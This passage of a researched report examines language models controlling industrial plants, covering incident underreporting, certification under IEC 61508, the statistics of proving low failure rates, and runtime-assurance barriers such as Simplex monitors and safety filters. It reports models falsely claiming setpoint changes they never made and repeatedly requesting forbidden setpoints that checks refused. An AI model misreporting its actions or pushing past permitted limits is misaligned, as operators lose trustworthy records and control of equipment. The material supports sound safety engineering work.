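None of the incidents above involved a language model sending a harmful command to industrial equipment. Such a case may still have occurred, because the accounts come from recall filings, news reports and company statements, which might not cover an accident in a factory or a small waterworks.

The AWS case shows how an incident can stay hidden. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, and the details came out about two months later through four unnamed sources. Without them, outsiders might still know nothing about Kiro's role. Waymo, by contrast, had to submit dates, vehicle numbers and a description of the defect under federal recall rules, so outsiders can check whether its fixes worked.

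Even a published accident report may omit the model's role. If the chlorine assistant recommends a bad dose and the operator enters it by hand, the plant's log will record only the operator's action. Investigators would need the conversation with the assistant to learn where the number came from, and the software may not have saved it.

Near misses are even easier to overlook. When an interlock blocks a dangerous command, no one is hurt, and the plant may have no reason to report it. Yet these events would be the most useful for estimating how often a model sends dangerous commands. Outsiders know about the 11 refused commands in Joo and Kim's test chamber only because the researchers published their results.

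Incident databases that rely on the press also repeat its errors. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online incident tracker, cites one report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that number is from the summer recall. Rivers gives 4,488 for the November recalls.

An empty record would prove little about how many incidents have occurred. If each incident has a probability *r* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that *n* incidents all stay hidden is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Ten incidents would all stay hidden about 35% of the time with *r* = 0.1, and about 0.1% of the time with *r* = 0.5. Nobody knows *r* for language models in industrial plants. It probably varies with the damage, since reporters are more likely to cover a town losing its drinking water than a spoiled batch of paint. An absence of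 reports is therefore better evidence against large disasters than against small or moderate harm.

The record also doesn't include how much these systems are used. Ten incidents in a million hours of operation would be far less worrying than ten in a thousand. Few companies appear to let a language model control physical equipment, so the list of accidents may be short because the practice is rare.

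### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction covers AI in any "cyber-physical system", which Gartner says includes industrial controls, robots and drones. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal.

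Gartner's public announcement supports this forecast with a hypothetical example in which a predictive model on a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. The announcement contains no data on past incidents, no method and no probability, and it refers Gartner's clients to a fuller report. The published forecast therefore rests on a plausible story and the analysts' judgement. The story also assumes that modern grids rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, whereas Verdantix found that the use of AI in real-time autonomous grid control was still limited.

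None of the incidents above closely resembles the event Gartner predicted. In San Francisco, a power cut stopped the AI-driven cars. The AWS interruption affected one tool in one region. The FAA failure halted a national service for hours, which shows that a fault in an ordinary network can have consequences on the scale Gartner describes. However, nobody has traced that failure to misconfigured AI.

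The wording will make the forecast hard to score even if something does happen. The announcement does not specify how much of a country's infrastructure has to stop, or for how long. It also counts configuration errors as AI failures. By that standard, the AWS case would count as misconfigured AI, though on a far smaller scale. Amazon insists that the misconfiguration means AI was not at fault. After a blackout, the grid company, the integrator and the developer would have strong reasons to argue about whether a configuration error counts as an AI failure.

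Gartner's main recommendation is a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. An override would help in its grid example if staff recognised the error before the regions lost power. But it must also leave the system in a safe state, and the stalled cars in San Francisco show that stopping is not always safe.

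## Can testing show that a model is safe enough?

Waymo learned only after putting its June update on the road that its cars would still enter closed lanes. The owner of a waterworks would want to know how often a model will choose a dangerous dose before connecting it. Makers of conventional protection equipment have long faced this kind of question. They answer it under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, and rely less on testing than one might expect.

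### How engineers certify protection equipment

Engineers begin with a hazard, such as too much chlorine in the drinking water, and work out how much protection it needs. They define a safety function, here "close the dosing line at 4.0 mg/L", and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level sets a target for how rarely the function should fail. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the target is the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

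| SIL | Failures when needed | Clean trials to show it | Dangerous failures in frequent or continuous use | Clean running to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | 3,400 years |
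| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours | 34,000 years |

The two "clean" columns, which are not part of the standard, show how much failure-free testing it would take to demonstrate the easier end of each range, based on a rule explained below.

Equipment can miss its target through two kinds of failure. A random failure comes from wear or a broken component, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of many similar parts. Suppose the shut-off valve seizes once in 100 years on average and staff test it every year. A seized valve then goes unnoticed for about half a year, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2. Staff can reduce this chance by testing the valve more often, and the owner can reduce it by adding a second valve.

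A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the program or the procedures. It recurs under the same conditions in every copy of the product, so adding a second identical controller doesn't help. It also has no wear rate to look up. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes ways of working, such as written specifications, reviews and change control, and makes them stricter at each higher safety level. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) describes how outside assessors, such as the inspection companies known as TÜVs, often check the result.

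Certification of safety software rests largely on how the software was built. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following the practices for a given level proves. Much conventional software, like language models, lacks a tested failure rate. But a protection program can be a few lines long, so an engineer can read all of it, while nobody can review a language model that way.

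Language models also blur the distinction between random and systematic failures. When GPT-5 dropped the minus sign on Hofmann and colleagues' test bench, the mistake looked random because the model handled most similar commands correctly. But the cause was in the model, as with a systematic failure, so replacing the server would not have fixed it.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some value, a tester needs enough clean trials that a model with that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

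(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* ≈ 3.0 and

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. For a system that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours instead of trials. Showing a rate below one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

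GPT-5 mini made no harmful mistakes in the 50 commands on the test bench, if its request for confirmation counts as harmless. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful mistakes at about 6%, or one command in 17. An operator who gave the chlorine assistant 20 commands a day therefore could not rule out an average of about one wrong setpoint a day.

The classic statement of the problem comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

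t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only even odds of running for another 1,000, and a 95% chance of lasting another 53. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, an engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 has to believe the million-hour figure almost fully before the test starts.

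Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that often cause failures early, and the faults that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

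According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who took their argument to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing the owner can do. Several of the rule's assumptions also fail for a language model.

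### Why a clean test means less for a language model

**The test cases differ from real use.** A test predicts how a system will perform in operation only if its cases are statistically like those the system will meet. Engineers can specify exactly when a shut-off valve must act, such as when chlorine reaches 4.0 mg/L. But an operator can phrase a request to an AI assistant in any number of ways, on a quiet day or during a storm. Hofmann and colleagues used commands generated by another language model. Suppose one real request in 100 arrives during a storm, and the assistant gets a tenth of those wrong but no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 1,000, but a test without storms would miss every failure, however long it ran.

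Engineers can't fill such gaps by interpolating between test results either. They can infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but they can't reason this way about software, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. For example, the assistant may handle "raise the target by 0.1" correctly and then misread "bump it up 0.1".

**The errors are correlated.** A tester may reach 3,000 trials by writing 100 versions of each of 30 situations. If the model passes or fails all versions of a situation together, the tester has effectively run only 30 trials. With no failures observed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

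A second model is also a weaker check when its failures correlate with the first model's. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by separate teams tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one command in 100 is hard, and each of two models independently gets half of the hard commands wrong and all the others right. Each model then fails on one command in 200, and both fail on a quarter of the hard commands, or one command in 400. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 40,000 found by multiplying their individual failure rates. Models trained on much the same text may share even more mistakes.

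**The same request can produce different answers.** A model's "temperature" setting controls its randomness, and developers can set it to zero so that the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text. The answer can still change, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition affects the rounding. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

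A model makes billions of additions, and rounding can make their results depend slightly on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two candidates for the next piece of output, such as "0.5" and "0.6", are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them. The chlorine setpoint may then depend on how many other people are using the service. An owner who runs the model on site can process requests one at a time or use software that keeps the order fixed, but either is likely to be slower.

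The 3/*n* rule allows for this variation because it treats each answer as a matter of chance. Engineers can reasonably run each test case once for PLC code, but relying on a single run is risky for a model. If the model gets a case wrong one time in ten, a single run will usually pass, and testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Du and Chan want a limit on how often a model's error exceeds a given size, because a proof of stability needs one. They found no such limit in earlier surveys of language models in driving, networks and other physical systems.

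Updating a system casts doubt on earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers have to run the repaired version for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. A new version of a language model can behave differently across all its tasks at once.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models and found that safety did not rise steadily from version to version. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which its developer had tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Much of the benchmark concerns safety in the AI companies' sense, such as refusing harmful requests, and none of it involved running a plant. Still, the findings are a good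 reason not to assume that one version's test results apply to the next.

At 20 commands a day, the water works would need 150 days to collect 3,000 real commands, and about four years to collect 30,000. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the count would restart each time and never reach either figure. The owner can either ask the supplier to keep one version available or run an open-weight model that nobody else can change. The evidence would then continue to apply, but the model's known faults would remain.

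### What the standards bodies propose

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, addressed the problem in technical report TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by what it does in relation to a safety function and by how well engineers can demonstrate that it has the properties the job requires.

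| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety system | A model decides when to close the dosing line |
| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the shut-off valve |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop a safety system | A model drafts the safety controller's program |
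| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect it indirectly | The assistant changes the setpoint, so the shut-off valve may have to act more often |
| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A model forecasts the electricity bill from exported data |

The other scale divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover part of the work and additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods yet reduces the risk enough. The class matters at levels A to C, where the report also assumes that the AI has stopped learning before it enters service. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class.

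One product can contain components from several classes. The ordinary code libraries beneath a neural network may belong to Class I, but according to the report, deep learning models themselves will probably fall into Class II or III. A general language model is hard to fit into Class II because someone would have to list the properties it needs and find a convincing method for each. If the chlorine assistant is in Class III, its owner has no recognised way to justify it at level C. The owner could look for stronger evidence or separate the assistant from the safety function thoroughly enough to move it to level D.

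TR 5469 offers guidance and examples, while its successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, these requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use them alongside existing safety standards. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work as bringing requirements management, configuration management and "solid proof of validity of the concept" to AI developers. Kindermann expected engineers to have to defend using AI in a safety system today, but thought they might one day have to defend leaving it out.

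None of this is fully in force. ISO/IEC lists the third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope does not mention Class III. Voting on the second part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, a supplier who advertises a language model as "certified to IEC 61508" should be able to say exactly which component the certificate covers.

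### What 271 million driverless miles can prove

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence against Littlewood and Strigini's pessimism. The company has run a complex AI system over enough miles that chance can't plausibly explain how much lower its crash rates are than those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

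The comparison depends on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. For crashes in which an airbag opened, the reduction is 82% without any correction.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and excludes incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors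 because they don't publish their mileage.

So statistics can show that an AI system causes less harm than the people it replaces, but the figures have gaps. They leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into work zones. They count only crashes, so they omit cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. They also combine all software releases, because each version has driven too few miles to assess separately, so a good average over several years can't show that the latest update is safe.

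Even after 271 million miles, Waymo does not yet report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, by the 3/*n* rule, that its rate is lower.

Above all, the evidence came after the cars were on the road, so Waymo could not have used it to justify the first driverless mile. The company says it decides whether a release is safe enough through a separate process, with its own tests and acceptance criteria.

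### Why one plant cannot copy this, and what simulation adds

A water works runs for 8,766 hours a year. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the easiest hourly target in the table, it would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure. An integrator with identical assistants in 30 towns could accumulate the same number of hours in about 14 months. But every town would have to keep the same model version and settings throughout, and the towns' pipes, sensors and water would still differ. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another.

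Waymo could also compare its cars with millions of human drivers, whose crashes appear in police records. There is no similar public record of how often control-room operators choose a wrong dose. Waymo's evidence includes about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault. A water company can't wait for a few dozen bad doses to calculate a rate, because a single one can reach a whole town, while a car crash usually harms a few people.

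Simulation can supply the missing trials. If a simulated command takes 20 seconds, one computer can run 3,000 in about 17 hours and 30,000 in a week. Engineers can replay recorded days from the plant, which brings the test cases closer to real use, and include far more storms than will ever hit the plant. They can also test situations too dangerous to create in reality. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

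With enough computing power, the number of trials stops being the main limit. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the rule or person that decides whether each result is correct. If engineers are only 90% sure that their simulator would reveal a dangerous dose, no number of clean runs will remove the other 10% of doubt. For example, the simulator may show chlorine mixing more evenly than it really does, so engineers have to compare its results with measurements from the real pipes.

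Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it doesn't. If the assistant triples the dose in one realistic simulated storm, the owner has enough reason to keep it away from the pump. A million simulated storms without a failure are weaker evidence, because the simulator may be inaccurate. When the failure rate must be very low, it is usually more practical to certify a simple barrier around the model than the model itself, because engineers can read the barrier's code line by line and test it at its limits.

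## How can engineers limit what the model is able to do?

A simple barrier between the model and the equipment must block or replace every dangerous command. The barrier therefore needs a safety integrity level, while the model stays uncertified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting what a learned controller may do, rather than verifying the controller.

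Engineers can limit what a model is able to do in the same way that hospitals limit how much painkiller patients can give themselves. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients press a button for more painkiller after surgery. The drug can be lethal and nobody can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to keep the dose safe however often the patient presses the button.

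### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed in the 1990s for upgrading industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found better setpoints and a better processing sequence. The line manager refused to install them because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

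*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts of Simplex: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. At the water works, the chlorine assistant would be the high-performance controller. The safe controller could be a fixed program that doses to 0.5 mg/L, and the monitor could switch to it whenever chlorine reaches 1.5 mg/L. Engineers have to design this switching rule for each plant.

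Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might take the system beyond the region where the trusted controller can keep it stable, and allows everything else. This is much easier than judging whether a command is correct. Nobody may know the ideal chlorine setpoint on a stormy afternoon, but engineers can calculate whether the fixed program could still bring the level back down. They also don't need to see inside the model. *ADMITBench* (2026) points to a version called Black-Box Simplex, made for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, as is usually the case with proprietary language models.

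Engineers also don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the untrusted controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A supplier could therefore replace the chlorine assistant's model every three months without invalidating the barrier's tests. The owner would still have to check whether the new model gives useful setpoints.

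Sha says engineers must verify three things: the complex software can't corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part always runs on time, and the trusted part works despite the faults the design is meant to tolerate. An assistant that shares a computer with the dosing program could violate the first two requirements. In the 1995 design, the software under test can communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit. A chlorine assistant with an engineer's account on the PLC could bypass such a unit, however good it was.

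Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. They invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the second controller can handle.

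A second copy of the language model would be a poor trusted controller because it would share the first copy's design faults. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents and uses conventional software, such as a validated solver, as the trusted part.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Simplex belongs to a family of methods called runtime assurance, which check commands during operation and intervene when a limit is near. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a person, an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

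The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Operators at a water works might likewise disable a barrier that kept rejecting sensible doses.

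Auto GCAS is strong evidence that runtime assurance can work in service, but its task is relatively well defined. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and one standard manoeuvre avoids it. A plant owner may face several hazards that require opposite responses.

### A filter for a water tank

A switch between two controllers can flip back and forth near the limit. This chatter can wear out valves and pumps. One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the trusted controller keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition. Another is a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as needed to keep the system within the limit.

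Suppose a model controls the inflow to a water tank with a floor area of 10 m². The water must stay below 4 m and is now at 3.8 m, and 0.01 m³ flows out each second. If *h* is the level and *A* the area, the level changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / A

Let *b* = 4 − *h* be the room left in the tank, here 0.2 m. The filter lets this room shrink by no more than a fixed fraction γ of itself per second. With γ = 0.01 per second, the rule is

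db/dt ≥ −γb

The room shrinks as fast as the level rises, so db/dt = −(inflow − outflow) / A. Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives the largest permitted inflow:

inflow ≤ outflow + γA(4 − h) = 0.01 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.03 m³/s

If the model requests 0.05 m³/s, the filter cuts the inflow to 0.03. A request for 0.02 passes unchanged.

Without the filter, an inflow of 0.05 would raise the water by 4 mm per second and reach the limit in 50 seconds. With the filter, the permitted inflow falls as the tank fills, to 0.02 at 3.9 m and 0.01 at 4 m, where it equals the outflow. Even if the model's command stays at 0.05 indefinitely, the level will approach 4 m without passing it. The quantity *b* is a simple example of a control barrier function, and engineers can use the same method for more complex systems if they have a good enough mathematical model of how the system changes over time.

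The filter is one line of arithmetic, which a PLC can run on every cycle and an engineer can check by hand. The inflow stays fixed between calculations. At 3.8 m, an inflow of 0.03 would use up the remaining room in 100 seconds, so the filter must recalculate within that time. Choosing γ = 0.1 would let the tank fill faster near the top, but would reduce this interval to 10 seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a way to eliminate chatter, but Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, list chatter among the drawbacks of filters. An integrator should therefore test for chatter with the actual valve and sensor.

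### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

The tank filter limits one command at a time. Du and Chan study when an entire control loop stays stable while a language model keeps changing its settings. In their design, the model picks setpoints, limits or other settings every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller runs the fast loop. The settings stay fixed between the model's answers, and every answer passes through a safety filter.

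To treat a wrong answer as a disturbance, they write the model's answer as θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ the model's error. They assume that large errors are rare, in the sense that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most some known value β(ε):

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

They also assume that an error δ in the setting changes the fast controller's output by at most *L*|δ|, where *L* is a constant. A limited model error then causes a limited disturbance. If the fast loop can absorb disturbances of that size, the process stays within a band around its ideal course. The band's width depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between its answers.

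Suppose the chlorine controller corrects 10% of the gap between the reading and the setpoint each second. If the model chooses 0.7 mg/L when the ideal is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and the correction is off by 0.02 mg/L per second. If the loop has no delay, the chlorine settles smoothly at 0.7 mg/L. The loop is stable, but the water has too much chlorine. Stability only means the process doesn't diverge, so the plant still needs a separate limit on the dose.

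Du and Chan call this a template because each system has to supply its own assumptions about the controller, the model's errors and the times between answers. It becomes a theorem for a particular plant only once someone justifies those assumptions. Engineers can usually measure how the controller responds and decide how often to call the model. The bound on the model's errors, β, is harder to establish. Du and Chan say it may fall slowly, so that very large errors are not negligibly rare. They consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

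An ordinary range limit avoids part of this problem. The PLC at the water works accepts setpoints only from 0.2 to 2.0 mg/L, so if the ideal is 0.5, the error can never exceed 1.5, whatever the model returns. If engineers narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.7, the error can't exceed 0.2. They no longer need to know how often the model makes huge mistakes, because the PLC won't carry them out. However, the assistant could not raise the setpoint far enough on a day when the water needed 0.9.

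### Sixty-one commands to a real plant

Joo and Kim tested such limits on the plant that dries the air in their test chamber. The plant consists of commercial machines controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it every day.

The language model could change the plant only through one piece of software, which applied the same checks in the same order to every command:

1. Is this setpoint on the list allowed for the run?
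2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's absolute limits, maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and waiting time between changes?

If a command passed, the software wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. It recorded refused commands too.

The researchers made 14 live runs of two tasks, using GLM-5.2 and, in some of the humidity runs, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. The models had to learn from refusals which setpoint they could change and within what limits. The humidity task used the dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense. Drier air has a lower dew point.

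| | Humidity task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the goal | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

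Both unsuccessful runs began with a chamber still warm from other groups' experiments. In one, the model sent no commands for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes because of repeated refusals. Joo and Kim say neither run shows whether the goal was achievable.

The checks refused 25 (41%) of the 61 commands that reached them. Fifteen named a forbidden setpoint (including the 11 attempts to change the chilled water), nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. A model that knew the rules in advance would probably have made fewer such requests, so 41% is not a typical error rate. Every setpoint change during a run went through the checks, and the software restored the original setpoint after each run.

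The models' own reports were much less reliable. In GLM-5.2's runs, between 24% and 68% of factual claims were unsupported by the evidence the model had at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant before each answer, the share was 4% to 19%. Models falsely reported setpoint changes in at least four of the 14 runs. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety software's log should be the official record.

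The study supports using one checked path, but it covers only one plant and two fairly harmless tasks. Nobody attacked the model. No one changed the plant by hand during a run either, so the check for recent human action never had to refuse a command. That check could matter a great deal at a waterworks, where an assistant might otherwise reverse an operator's emergency adjustment.

Two laboratory systems place checks close to the hardware. *APEXA* (2026) lets language models move motors at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Its server checks limit switches, position limits, speed, the duration of a movement and whether a move would cover more than half the motor's range. The study reports no breach in 200 adversarial trials across four models. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a model runs a machine that coats mirrors, and its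 commands pass through the same interlocks as the buttons on the operators' panels. An interlock that blocks a person therefore also blocks the model, so nobody has to write a second set of rules. The developers have not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it.

### Testing a recovery plan before it runs

Range and step limits check one number at a time, but recovery from a fault can take several coordinated moves. For their simulated mixing unit and reactor, Vyas and colleagues built a system that tests a complete plan before it is carried out.

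The language model chooses a route back to an acceptable state and proposes the commands. A program then checks the results of a simulated run against the interlocks, the operating limits and a maximum recovery time. It also checks that the process doesn't overshoot too far and that no valve or pump has to move faster than it can. A rejected plan goes back to the model with the specific reason. If no plan passes in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

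| Model | Mixing unit | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 runs succeeded | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 | 23 of 30 |

The check made the biggest difference for GPT-4.1-mini when the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. The model needed about two retries on average, but it produced an acceptable plan in all ten runs. Without the check, the reactor would have received some of the rejected plans.

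The failures in the table are less alarming than they look. In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed when the model used up its retries and the conventional fallback took over, even if the reactor kept operating. The scores measure how useful the model was. An owner would also want to know how often plans that passed the check caused harm. The study can't be used to estimate this for real equipment because the plant was a simulation too. Vyas and colleagues say a real plant, with noisy sensors and worn parts, would need extra margins in the check.

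### The safe region must be known

A process can be within its limits even when no controller can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. They distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which a controller can still prevent the process from breaking one later.

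The tank filter ignores this difference because it assumes that the inlet valve responds at once. Suppose the valve takes 60 seconds to close at a steady rate, and the inflow is 0.05 m³/s. The water keeps rising until the inflow has dropped to 0.01 m³/s, which takes 48 seconds and adds almost 1 m³, or about 10 cm of water. At 3.95 m, the water is still below the limit but will pass it whatever the controller does. The valve has to start closing by the time the water reaches about 3.90 m.

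Finding this boundary is easy for one tank but hard for a refinery. Engineers who can prove only a small region safe have to restrict the model to it. Jäger and colleagues point out that Simplex can let the untrusted controller operate only within the trusted controller's proven region. For a mobile robot, they enlarge that region by preparing several trusted controllers and choosing among them according to the situation.

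A barrier also can't guard against a hazard that its designers didn't include. The safety software on the mirror-coating machine protects the machine but contains no description of the coating process, so its developers had to judge the finished mirrors separately. Placing a checker in front of a language model doesn't automatically create a Simplex system. *ADMITBench*, which uses an independent program to judge industrial advice from language models, states that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

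### A wrong reading can defeat the barrier

The filter in the tank example needs accurate values for the water level and outflow. If the level sensor reads 0.3 m too low and the model keeps requesting more water, the filter will hold the measured level just below 4 m while the real level approaches 4.3 m. If the outlet is blocked but the filter still assumes an outflow of 0.01 m³/s, the level can climb to 4.1 m. Engineers can allow for known errors by lowering the limit, for instance to 3.7 m if the sensor may be off by 0.3 m. A sensor that sticks at 2 m needs a different remedy, such as a separate float switch that closes the inlet.

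Wrong readings can also trigger a barrier unnecessarily. Joo and Kim's records include a real cascade of shutdowns that began with a humidity reading held at 0%. A simple check for impossible values might not have caught the faulty reading, because the plant mostly operates below about 5% humidity, where its sensors are unreliable.

Auto GCAS stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. This works when a pilot is there to fly. But if the barrier around the chlorine assistant loses its sensor, it should also withdraw the assistant's permission to write, because the model would otherwise have the most freedom when nobody could check it.

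### Small permitted steps can add up

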